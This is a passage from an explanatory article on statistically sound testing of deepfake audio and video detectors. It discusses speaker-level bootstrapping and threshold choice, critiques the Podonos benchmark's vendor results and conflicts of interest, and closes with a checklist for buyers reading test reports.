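The same problem affects deepfake tests. If each speaker contributes k clips and ρ is the correlation between errors on clips from the same speaker, the variance of the error rate grows by a factor of

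1 + (k − 1)ρ.

Suppose that 25 speakers contribute 40 clips each and 5% of the 1,000 clips cause false alarms. If the clips were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. If ρ, the correlation between clips from the same speaker, is 0.1, the variance is 4.9 times as large and the margin is 3.0 points. If all the clips came from one room, adding more from that room would not show how much the error rate varies between rooms.

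A bootstrap can account for speakers who appear in more than one clip. The tester draws speakers at random, with replacement, and includes all the clips of each speaker drawn. The tester then calculates the error rates, repeats the process 1,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) resamples speakers this way to compare the EERs of deepfake classifiers. If a test has only three rooms, resampling them would be too unstable, so it is better to list the result for each room.

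A tester who also wants to choose a new threshold needs separate speakers for that step. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of video deepfakes, divides its recordings into two halves with no person's session in both, sets the threshold on one half and measures false alarms on the other. It then swaps the halves, and it re-estimates the thresholds in each of 1,000 bootstrap rounds. The target was 5% false alarms, but the actual rates ranged from 3.7% to 6.3% across detectors and datasets.

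### Vendor claims and the Podonos benchmark

Vendors often claim about 99% accuracy, usually on test sets and at thresholds they chose themselves. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, published its *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* in May 2026 to make such claims comparable. The project's technical description, *Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, lists 4,524 English clips in six file formats, half genuine and half from about 25 speech generators. Podonos kept the labels private and scored each product's verdicts at its own threshold. The last column of the table applies the published error rates to the bank's 100,000 calls.

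| System | Accuracy | False alarms | Misses | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble AI | 98.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| Aurigin AI | 96.8% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Hive | 83.5% | 2.4% | 30.5% | 2.8% |
| Reality Defender | 71.3% | 53.7% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Public wav2vec 2.0 classifier | 62.9% | 13.4% | 60.8% | 0.3% |
| Public LCNN classifier | 50.0% | 100% | 0% | 0.1% |

Resemble has the highest accuracy, but if one call in 1,000 were fake, a larger share of Aurigin's alarms would be correct, and its overall accuracy would be 98.5%, against 97.5% for Resemble. A classifier that never raised an alarm would have a higher accuracy than either, at 99.9%. F1, another popular measure, is no more reliable. LCNN labels every clip fake, yet its F1 is 0.667, while the wav2vec 2.0 classifier's is 0.514.

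Reality Defender returned no verdict on 17.2% of the clips because they were too short, and its results cover only the rest. Counting the missing verdicts as errors would lower its accuracy to 59%.

Podonos concludes that the public classifiers failed because their training data, ASVspoof 2019, is out of date. That is probably part of the reason, but an unsuitable threshold can also make a classifier flag everything, as the results on In-the-Wild suggest. Podonos leaves out EER because nobody can set the threshold it relies on in real use, but reporting it would have helped to separate the two explanations.

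Podonos, which runs the benchmark, has commercial ties to its first winner, Resemble AI. It names Resemble among the companies it has worked with, although Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark* calls Podonos independent. Podonos also evaluated Resemble's speech generator, Chatterbox, before its release, and Chatterbox produced some of the benchmark's fakes. Resemble could easily train its classifier on speech from its own generator. None of this shows that Podonos favoured Resemble, but a buyer should ask for the results without the Chatterbox clips. Vendors also describe the results generously. In *Independently benchmarked as the leader in accuracy and cost efficiency*, on Aurigin's website, Sennhauser says that the benchmark confirms Aurigin's lead in accuracy, although Aurigin came second on that measure in May.

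The test conditions were fairly easy. The genuine clips come from three public collections of people reading aloud, and the described processing includes file format conversion but no noise, room acoustics or phone transmission. Developers may have trained on the same genuine recordings. Anyone with those collections could also identify the genuine test clips, even though the labels are private.

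The second edition of Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* added eight systems but kept the same clips. Whispeak came second with 97.7%, about 16 clips behind Resemble. Two equally accurate systems tested on separate sets of independent clips would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. By a later edition, Podonos had tested 28 systems, and Neural Defend led with 99.93%. In Neural Defend's own test on EchoFake, its ARCAS 290M classifier caught only 57.6% of replayed fakes. A score on clean read speech is therefore a poor guide to performance on replayed speech, even when someone other than the developer holds the labels.

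### A one-page report

A short report can give a buyer enough information to judge a classifier for one use:

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Use | The decision the classifier supports, and what happens after an alarm |
| Classifier | Version, test date and any known overlap between training and test data |
| Threshold | Its value, who set it, when, and on which recordings |
| Labels | Whether replayed, denoised or codec-processed genuine speech counts as genuine |
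| Test speech | Numbers of clips, speakers, devices and rooms in each class; generators and their release dates |
| Results for each condition | False alarms, misses and "uncertain" verdicts at the fixed threshold, with 95% intervals; EER alongside |
| Worst results | The generator, device and group of speakers with the highest error rates |
| Search | Number of processing chains tried, the worst one found, and error rates on held-out chains |
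| Expected alarms | Numbers of true and false alarms in a typical week, with the assumed share of fakes |
| Missing clips | How many the quality gate or the classifier rejected, by class |
| Interests | Who paid for the test, chose the data and held the labels |

The limits on false alarms and misses should be in writing before the test starts. The buyer should reject the classifier if either error rate exceeds its limit in a condition that is common in the intended use. If the uncertainty interval around either rate extends past its limit, the test needs more speakers, rooms or devices before anyone can approve the classifier.

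The buyer should reject the report itself, whatever its headline figure, if:

- it gives only an EER, or an accuracy calculated from one;
- the tester chose the threshold using the test labels;
- it combines false alarms and misses, or averages all conditions together;
- the tester altered only one class but presents the result as overall performance;
- clips that the classifier refused to judge have disappeared from the totals;
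- it claims a lower error rate than the number of independent speakers and recordings can support;
- the vendor has changed the model or threshold since the test.
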